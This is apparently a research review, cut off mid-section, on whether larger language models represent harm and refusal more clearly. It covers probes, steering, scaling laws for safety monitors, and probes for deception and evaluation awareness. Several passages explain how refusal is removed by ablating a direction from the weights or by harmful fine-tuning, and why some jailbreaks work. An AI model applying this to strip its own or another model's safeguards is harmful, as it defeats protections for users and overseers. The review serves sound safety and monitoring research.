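# Clearer internal representations of harm and refusal in larger language models: uses for defence and for removing safeguards

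## How a concept is read from a model's activations and changed there

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a large body of text, which gives a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones, which gives a chat model. A chat model will explain how to bake bread, for example, but will usually decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model computes many intermediate numbers before it replies, and some of these differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests, and between requests it refuses and those it answers.

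A company can train a small classifier on a model's activations to flag harmful requests. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can look for the activations that lead to refusal and erase them. Larger models might make both tasks easier, or only one.

### The residual stream and directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

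The value of this vector for one token at one layer is the activation, written h. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. The individual entries have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change the model's behaviour.

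Researchers look for directions in the space of a model's activations. A direction r is a vector of length 1 in this space, and the projection h·r measures how far an activation h lies along it. Their working assumption is that some concepts people recognise, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions, with a larger projection meaning more of the concept. Braun distinguishes this claim from the much stronger one that all or nearly all concepts work this way, and judges the stronger claim almost certainly false for transformers.

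The usual way to find a direction is very cheap. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

difference in means = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing the result by its length gives the unit vector r. *What Drives Representation Steering* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) computed its vector from 128 prompts of each kind, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32. For most of the 36 behaviours Braun examined, the vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles).

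A chat model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, so the subtraction mixes two directions. The harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful, while the refusal direction causes it to decline. The two may differ, so a direction that detects harmfulness well may work poorly for controlling refusal.

### Reading, adding and deleting

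To read a concept, researchers train a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on activations:

probability of "harmful" = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples. The probe does not change the model and is much smaller than it. The single-layer, last-token probe that Wu and Wei (2026) trained in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* has 3,584 weights, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

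Activation steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h ← h + αr

When r is a refusal direction, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing harmless requests and a negative α pushes it towards answering harmful ones. The right size of α varies between models. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with α = 100 and Llama 3 8B with α = 2.5, because the two models' activations are on different scales. Anyone who compares small models with large ones has to correct for this difference in scale, or the comparison will mostly measure it.

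Deleting a concept, or directional ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along r:

h ← h − (h·r)r

Since r has length 1, the new projection is h·r − h·r = 0, and the operation has no strength setting to tune. An attacker with access to the parameters can make the change permanent by removing the component along r from every weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream (W ← W − r rᵀW). Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this operation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to get chat models to answer requests they otherwise refuse.

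Deletion sets every activation's projection onto r to zero, but zero may not mean "harmless". For example, if harmless prompts have projections around 10 and harmful ones around 14, deletion moves both to zero, where the model normally has no activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, began producing nonsense after deletion.

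### Measuring how far apart two classes lie

Projecting the activations onto one direction gives a single number for each prompt. Two common measures of how well these numbers separate harmful from harmless prompts are the separability index d′ and AUROC. d′ is the difference between the two class means divided by the standard deviation the classes share. If their standard deviations differ, the divisor is the square root of the average of the two variances. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

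Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean score of 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Then d′ = 4. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The harmful score minus the harmless score averages 4, with a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. This difference is negative only when it is more than 2.83 standard deviations below its average, so the AUROC is about 0.998. If the standard deviation of both sets doubles to 2 and the means stay the same, d′ falls to 2 and the AUROC to about 0.92.

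The ideal probe changes too. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it is σ(4x − 8) in the first case and σ(x − 2) in the second, where x is the projection. Both probes put the boundary at x = 2, but the first gives a prompt at x = 3 a 98% chance of being harmful, while the second gives it 73%. In both cases, steering by adding 4r moves the average harmless prompt to the harmful mean.

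Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, large improvements near the top look small. Wu and Wei therefore use probe error, which is 1 − AUROC. In the example, probe error is about 0.08 for the wide classes and 0.002 for the narrow ones. It is more than thirty times larger for the wide classes, although the two AUROC scores are close.

### Four things that "cleaner" can mean

When somebody says that larger models represent harm or refusal more cleanly, they could mean any of four properties.

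Separability is how well a flat boundary divides the two classes, and d′ and AUROC measure it.

A concept's dimension is the number of directions needed to represent it. Deleting one direction removes refusal completely only if refusal has no others. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to right angles. When they deleted the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the time on other requests, such as those that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

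Localisation refers to how small a part of the network accounts for an effect. Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of a refusal vector through the connections between components downstream of the layer where they added it. In three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, between 8% and 11% of those connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the remaining connections alone recovered almost none.

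Causal leverage is how much the model's behaviour changes when someone changes the direction. For refusal, the natural measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a judge finds the model answered harmfully. For other behaviours, Braun uses the slope of a line that shows how fast the model's preference for one answer over another grows as α increases.

These four can differ even for an activation with just two coordinates that vary independently. Suppose the harmful and harmless means are 4 apart on the first coordinate, where each class has a standard deviation of 4, and 1 apart on the second, where each has a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference-in-means direction points mostly along the first coordinate, where the classes overlap heavily, so using it as a probe gives a d′ of about 1.06 and an AUROC of about 0.77. The best linear probe weights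 each coordinate by the gap between its means divided by its variance. This gives the first coordinate almost no weight and raises d′ to about 4.1 and AUROC to 0.998.

If a larger model halves the noise on the second coordinate, the best probe's d′ nearly doubles, to about 8. The two means stay the same, so the steering vector computed from their difference does not change, even though the two classes are much easier to separate.

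In real models, the best direction for reading a concept also differs from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous range of directions from a noise-adjusted probe to the difference in means. They compared how well each direction steered at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in means than those that worked best for reading. The study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so it is evidence about the method in general, not about refusal in particular.

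The later layers of a network respond more strongly to some directions than to others. A probe's training takes no account of this, so the probe can find a direction that has little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Gemma 2 9B into many small features and ranked them by their weight in a truth probe and by their effect on the output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features used by both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features used only by the probe.

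The gap can be partly closed. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect, and the median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. That loss seems small, and the result suggests that directions good for both detection and steering often exist even when ordinary probe training misses them.

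*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a linear map recovered a true-or-false label perfectly, but adding the corresponding direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of four doses. This is limited evidence, because the doses were small (at most 8.6% of a typical activation's length).

The other properties do not reliably predict one another either. The eleven refusal directions of Joad and colleagues are geometrically distinct, but adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, as if they all adjusted a single control. A single direction had a large effect even though the representation was high-dimensional. On localisation, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites earlier work on editing facts in language models, which found that knowing where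 a fact was stored did not predict whether an edit there would succeed.

### The dual-use claim

The dual-use claim is that representations of harm and refusal become clearer as models grow, and that this helps both people who defend a model and people who remove its safeguards. (West and Aydin's "alignment paradox" is a broader argument of this kind.) In its strongest form, the claim predicts a change in all four properties. Separability should rise, so that probe error falls. Dimension should shrink towards a single direction. Refusal should depend on a smaller share of the layers and components. Leverage should grow, so that a push of the same relative size, or the deletion of one direction, changes behaviour more.

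Monitoring a model and removing its refusal depend on different properties of the representation. A monitor needs only separability. Removing refusal requires low dimension and high leverage, but a direction that is only mediocre as a probe can be enough. A model could therefore become steadily easier to monitor without its refusal becoming any easier to remove.

There are reasons to take the strong version of the claim seriously. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that better-separated behaviours were also easier to steer, with a correlation of 0.76, and they warn that the finding could help people manipulate models as well as control them. However, their result compares behaviours, while the claim is about model size. Wu and Wei find that probe error falls as models grow, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful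 Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the parameters behind harmful answers also become easier to separate from those behind ordinary abilities, which is relevant to localisation. The early evidence that larger models are easier to steer is weaker. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family of base models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, but it had levelled off by 2.8 billion, and these models never went through refusal training.

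## How accurately harm can be read as models grow

Probes usually detect harm more accurately in larger models. The best evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who measured probe error in 20 base models and found that it falls steadily with size. The rate depends on the model family and the kind of harm. Error falls more slowly for requests hidden inside a jailbreak (text written to get around a model's refusals) than for the same requests in plain wording.

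### Early evidence from true and false statements

Researchers saw this pattern in how models represent truth before they measured it for harm. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared how the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2 represent simple factual statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They recorded the activation at the end of each statement and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most.

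In the 7B model, statements about which of two numbers is larger clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would tend to mistake true statements of the other kind for false ones and vice versa. In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both kinds.

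Probes also transferred better in the two larger models. Probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, which suggests that they had learned more than the topic or wording of their training examples.

Marks and Tegmark then used the probes' directions to change the models' answers. They added each direction to the models' activations on false statements and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels the statement true with as much confidence as it labels true statements). For probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 in the 13B model and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the difference-in-means score fell to 0.58 and the logistic regression score rose to 0.55.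 With only two model sizes, this is weak evidence of a trend either way.

Later studies support the link between capability and transfer, with some caveats. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But it counts anything better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5) as a success, and the 70B model is also from a newer generation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well only from the middle layers onwards. Probes from early layers were nearly perfect on plain statements but labelled the negated versions almost exactly backwards.

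### Why public harm datasets hide the trend

The public safety datasets make a trend for harm hard to see, because small models already do very well on many of them. Wu and Wei trained probes on 26 of these datasets. On the 14 where they could make the comparison, they also trained a simple classifier on the words of each text alone. It reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, so the words are often enough to predict the label. With just 32 labelled examples, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more on half of the 14, which leaves little room for a 70B model to do better. The other half left more room for improvement at 32 examples, but none of the 14 had enough data to train a probe on many more than 30,000 labels.

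*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same saturation. Its probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, were more than 98% accurate at every size when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted short word sequences usually scored above 95%.

The probes' accuracy fell sharply on a new dataset. After training on one public dataset, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 29% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the probe on the 70B version caught only 13%. Part of this drop may come from the cutoff between harmful and harmless rather than from the representation. The cutoff is fixed, so if all the probe's scores shift on a new dataset, accuracy can fall even when the two classes remain well separated.

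In a second, stronger test, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. They had mostly learned the form of harmful requests in these datasets, so a fair test of whether larger models represent harm better has to keep the form of the request constant.

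### Six datasets of matched pairs

Wu and Wei built their datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Three of the six datasets are labelled for truth, sycophancy or policy violation rather than for whether a request is harmful. The truth pairs change the answer in a factual statement. For example, a man served in the US Army in one version and in the Marine Corps in the other. In the sycophancy pairs, a user makes the true or false claim and the assistant agrees with it. Each policy-violation pair shows the same content with two different policy clauses, only one of which the content breaks.

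The other three use harmful requests. For the general-harm pairs, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections in everyday wording and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. In one pair, the harmful request is for a home printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is for a printer that can produce passable stage money. The jailbreak pairs put both requests in the same jailbreak, taken from 257 public templates, or disguise both with one of four encodings, such as a letter-shifting cipher. The prompt-injection pairs hide both requests in the same e-mail, web page or other data that an AI agent might read while doing a task.

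The 20 base models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. For each model and dataset, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten amounts of data, from 32 labels to a million, and tested them on 36,000 separate examples.

The researchers compared two kinds of probe. The first reads a single layer at the last token. The second, CC++, reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. For the 7B model, CC++ has 100,352 weights, almost thirty times as many as the last-token probe.

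### How error falls with model size

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 in the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 to 0.056 in the 72B version. The seven sizes in between and at the ends lie close to a power law:

E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and A is the predicted error at one billion. Doubling the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. For models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, the formula gives:

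E(7) = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098

E(70) = 0.15 × 70^(−0.22) ≈ 0.059

A model ten times as large therefore has about 40% less error. In AUROC the same improvement is only from 0.90 to 0.94.

The last-token probe also follows a power law. With a million labels, CC++ beat it by 0.08 AUROC in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 in the 32B and 72B models. In the larger models, then, one layer at the last token held nearly all the information that CC++ could find by reading the whole network. The best layer for the last-token probe stayed between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every model size.

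Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more numbers to work with. Wu and Wei found that vector length predicted the error about as well as parameter count did, and slightly better on truth, so their data cannot fully separate the effect of better representations from that of longer vectors. But vector length is not the only factor, because in OLMo-3 7B, where it stays the same throughout training, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished base model.

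### How error falls with more labels

A probe also needs enough examples to reach the error that the size law predicts. Wu and Wei describe this with a second formula, where D is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, which is guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N). The probe is halfway there when D = B/√N, which is about 1,300 labels for a 7B model and 400 for a 70B model. The formula gives these errors on the truth dataset:

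| Labels | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.076 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

A probe on a larger model ends up more accurate and needs fewer labelled examples to get there. With 10,000 labels, the probe on the 70B model is already more accurate than the probe on the 7B model would be with any number of labels.

Individual models deviate from this smooth curve, typically by 0.03 and at most by 0.115. For instance, the 32B model needed 4,700 labels to reduce its error on truth to 0.20, while the 14B model needed only 2,100.

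The size law works better as a forecast. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, it predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A harder test used only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3B, to predict the errors of the 32B and 72B models. The law came within 0.02 in 68% of those cases, compared with 23% when assuming the error stayed at its 3B level.

### Differences between model families

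The fitted error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of the six tasks and five families, for both kinds of probe, but the rate varied a lot. On the truth task, doubling model size multiplied the CC++ error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 61% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3.

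Some of this spread is probably noise. Ministral-3 has only three base models and OLMo-3 only two, and a power law can pass through any two points. When Wu and Wei refitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimate settled only once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. By this standard, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 may well have the same slope as Qwen2.5, but Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 seem to improve faster.

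"Size" is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. Two such models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, had errors between those predicted for dense models of their total size and of their active size, but closer to the prediction for total size.

### Harmful requests, in the open and in disguise

The four tasks closest to what a safety monitor does improve at quite different rates. The table below gives Wu and Wei's fits for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5. The last two columns apply the size law to models of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

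| Task | A | α | Change in error per doubling | B | Error at 7B | Error at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 112 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 111 | 0.064 | 0.042 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 2,388 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 2,135 | 0.115 | 0.071 |

Plainly worded harm is the easiest to read, and accuracy on it improves the fastest as models grow. The general harm and jailbreak datasets use mostly the same requests, so the difference in error comes largely from the text or encoding around them. Both errors fall with size, but the jailbreak error goes from nearly five times the general harm error at 7B to more than seven times at 70B. Halving the error takes a model about 5 times as large for general harm and about 28 times as large for jailbreaks.

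Larger models also needed fewer labels. To reach an error of 0.10 on general harm, the 0.5B model needed 560,000 labels, the 7B model 920 and the 72B model 120. On jailbreaks, no model smaller than 14B reached that error even with a million labels, and the 72B model needed 20,000. These are measured values. The label law fits poorly for general harm and prompt injection, where error drops quickly at first and then slowly. For general harm, it predicts that the 7B model needs only about 200 labels to reach 0.10.

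There is some reason to doubt the very low error on general harm. A check of the labels flagged about 5% of the pairs, mostly because the request labelled harmful seemed too mild or unclear. If those requests were harmless, even a perfect detector of harm would have an error of about 0.025, well above the 0.009 in the table. Either the check was too strict, or the probe partly relies on traces of how Claude wrote the two sides of each pair. Wu and Wei tried to prevent this by tracking words that kept appearing on one side and balancing them in later pairs, but some imbalance remained.

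The policy-violation result is weaker for a different reason. Its labels mix human votes, listed categories and language models' judgements, and its error barely falls with size in some model families. In Gemma-4, each doubling of model size cuts the error by only about 3%.

An error of 0.071 is large for a monitor that must rarely flag harmless requests. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless requests would catch about 40% of the harmful ones at an error of 0.071, and about 85% at 0.009. Under the size law, the error keeps falling as models grow but never reaches zero at any finite size. When Wu and Wei added a fixed minimum to their formulas, its best-fit value was between 0 and 0.002, so they found no hard limit within the range of sizes they tested.

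### Recognising harm without refusing

All these fits come from base models, which have had no refusal training, so they measure recognition of harm rather than refusal. The assistant refuses in the jailbreak and prompt-injection examples, but Wu and Wei added the same refusal to both sides of every pair, so it cannot help the probe tell the two sides apart.

The results may still apply to chat models, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes trained on base models kept a similar AUROC on later versions of those models.

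Wu and Wei also only read activations and never changed them, so their laws bear on the defender's half of the dual-use claim alone.

### Deception and evaluation awareness

Other safety-relevant concepts do not always become easier to read as models grow. One example is evaluation awareness, here meaning how well a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that probe AUROC rose with size along a power law across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Qwen2.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5B to 0.79 at 3B, fell to 0.69 at 7B and was 0.73 at 32B. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2B to 0.59 at 27B.

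The best layer also shifted from close to the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models to within the first few layers in the 14B and 32B models. If a study reads every model at the same relative depth, this shift could look like a change in how clearly the models represent the concept.

These results conflict with the pattern for harm, but the method also made high accuracy much harder to reach. Manek computed each direction from 203 pairs of prompts and tested it on a different dataset, while Wu and Wei trained on up to a million examples and tested on others of the same kind. The AUROC in Gemma may therefore fall because the direction transfers badly, not because the representation is weaker.

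Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) did find, in *Caught in the Act*, that probes detected deception more accurately in larger models. They asked six models based on Qwen2.5 to argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes were near chance in the 1.5B models and 70–80% accurate in the ordinary models of 7B and above. They were over 90% accurate in the 7B variant that DeepSeek had trained for step-by-step reasoning.

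This study is small, and its trend has another possible explanation. Each model wrote its own arguments, and the smaller ones were worse at following the instruction to deceive, so their probes may have had worse examples to learn from. A separate classifier labelled 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be real deception. Probes that are accurate on one kind of text can also fail on another, whatever the model's size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that a change of writing style reduced the accuracy of probes on Gemma 3 27B to chance until the training data covered more styles.

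Boxo and colleagues also estimated how many directions carry information about deception. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B model. Longer activation vectors explain some of this roughly fivefold increase, but the 14B model's vectors are only 2.5 times as long. In these models, deception became easier to read but harder to erase with size, contrary to the strong version of the dual-use claim.

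## Where the separation between harmful and harmless requests comes from

Wu and Wei's probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in base models, so pretraining must produce much of the separation. Refusal training seems to sharpen it only a little, and mainly changes how the model uses the information. A chat model can still answer a request it represents as harmful or refuse one it represents as harmless.

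It is less clear how far the recognition of harm and refusal are concentrated in particular layers, and there is very little evidence that either becomes more concentrated as models grow.

### Two directions at two token positions

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from activations at the last of these tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at that token with those at the last token of the request, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each token's activation draws on all the tokens before it, so the activations at both positions can draw on the whole request.

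The models refused less often when the researchers left out the closing tokens, so part of the processing that leads to refusal happens after the request has ended. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

The most informative requests for distinguishing harmfulness from refusal are harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to sever one's employment with a company. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last closing token, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama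 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

A difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and one at the end of the closing tokens gives a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

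Both directions produce refusals, so these results alone do not show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply-inversion task, in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which also sounds like a refusal.

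For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represented the requests as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The test is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though the model had no reason to find those requests more harmful. The refusal direction may therefore partly represent a general preference for negative replies over positive ones. This fits the researchers' view that the refusal direction mostly represents surface features of refusal.

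The harmfulness direction also varies more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other kinds of harm. The same average for the refusal directions was 0.89.

The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals helps explain why some jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks that added an optimised string or placed the request inside a template weakened the refusal signal, but the model often still represented the request as harmful. Rewording the request to persuade the model sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal should therefore work better against added strings and templates than against persuasive rewording.

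### What base models already represent

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with the base models they came from. Probes on three base models separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, and probes on their chat versions reached 0.946 to 0.976. The researchers conclude that the separation is a property of the pretrained representation.

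That conclusion is broadly right, but AUROC makes the gain from chat training look smaller than it is. Probe error (1 − AUROC) ranges from 0.056 to 0.093 in the base models and from 0.024 to 0.054 in the chat models, so chat training may remove roughly half of the remaining error. A classifier that used only which words each prompt contained had an AUROC of about 0.84, or an error of 0.16. The words alone therefore account for most of the improvement over guessing. Pretraining removes about half of the error that is left, and chat training then reduces it by a smaller absolute amount.

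A larger comparison found no consistent gain from chat training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes on what each part of each layer adds to the residual stream and compared the AUROC averaged over layers. An average over all layers could hide an improvement at the best layer, so this result does not necessarily contradict the smaller study.

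One plausible reason that a base model represents harm, even though pretraining provides no labels for it, is that doing so helps the model predict text. A passage about making a bomb is more likely than a cooking recipe to continue with a warning, an arrest or a casualty count, so a model that tracks the difference will make better predictions. Representing harm as a direction is also convenient because every later layer reads the residual stream through a linear projection. The probe results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

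Wu and Wei's truth probe improved greatly over the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, which suggests that structure like the separation between harmful and harmless requests builds up during pretraining.

### Recognition after fine-tuning removes refusal

If the ability to recognise harm comes mostly from pretraining, a model that no longer refuses harmful requests should still recognise them as harmful. Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning six chat models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After 100 examples, the models' refusal rates on AdvBench fell from over 90% to 6% or less.

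The researchers trained a probe on each original model before the attack, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997 in all 24 tests, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 in the original model. Across all six models after 100 examples, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and was higher than the word-based classifier's in 67 of 72 tests.

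The probe's cutoff between harmful and harmless prompts was much less reliable. With the original cutoff, accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% and was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 tests. The attack shifts the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction, which AUROC does not measure.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 2. The probe flags about 98% of harmful prompts. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the averages become −3 and 1. The AUROC is still 0.998, but the probe now flags only 16% of harmful prompts, and its accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts falls to 58%.

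A defender can try to correct the cutoff by measuring how the scores of known harmless prompts have moved. Lee and colleagues did this on four models, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, so labelling every prompt harmful would have scored 67%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples barely changed how strongly the models represented new harmful requests as harmful, even as the models began to answer them. However, the representation of refusal also changed little. The fine-tuning may therefore have damaged how later computation uses these representations, which neither measurement would detect.

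Some evidence suggests that refusal and the recognition of harm are not cleanly separated. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) set the weights behind refusal to zero and asked the models whether requests were harmful. In Qwen2.5 14B, the share of harmful requests that the model labelled harmful fell from 99% to 63% with one method of choosing the weights, and to 18% with a second that removed 2,600 times as many. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share stayed at 99%, but the share of harmless requests labelled harmful rose from 2% to 39% with the first method and 63% with the second.

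Removing so many weights may have caused general damage to the model, which would make the more extreme results less informative. A model can also answer a question about harm incorrectly even when a probe can recover the right answer from its activations. Even so, a model's ability to label a request as harmful seems to depend partly on the same weights as its refusals.

### What refusal training adds

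Each transformer layer has two parts, which take turns adding to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Weng and colleagues measured how much each part pushes the model towards refusing. They passed the residual stream through the model's output layer, which gives a score z for every possible next token, and compared the tokens that typically begin refusals with those that typically begin helpful answers:

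refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens)

The contribution of an attention or MLP part is the change in refusal evidence when its output is added. The researchers averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. A part that raised the refusal evidence by the same amount on every prompt would therefore score zero.

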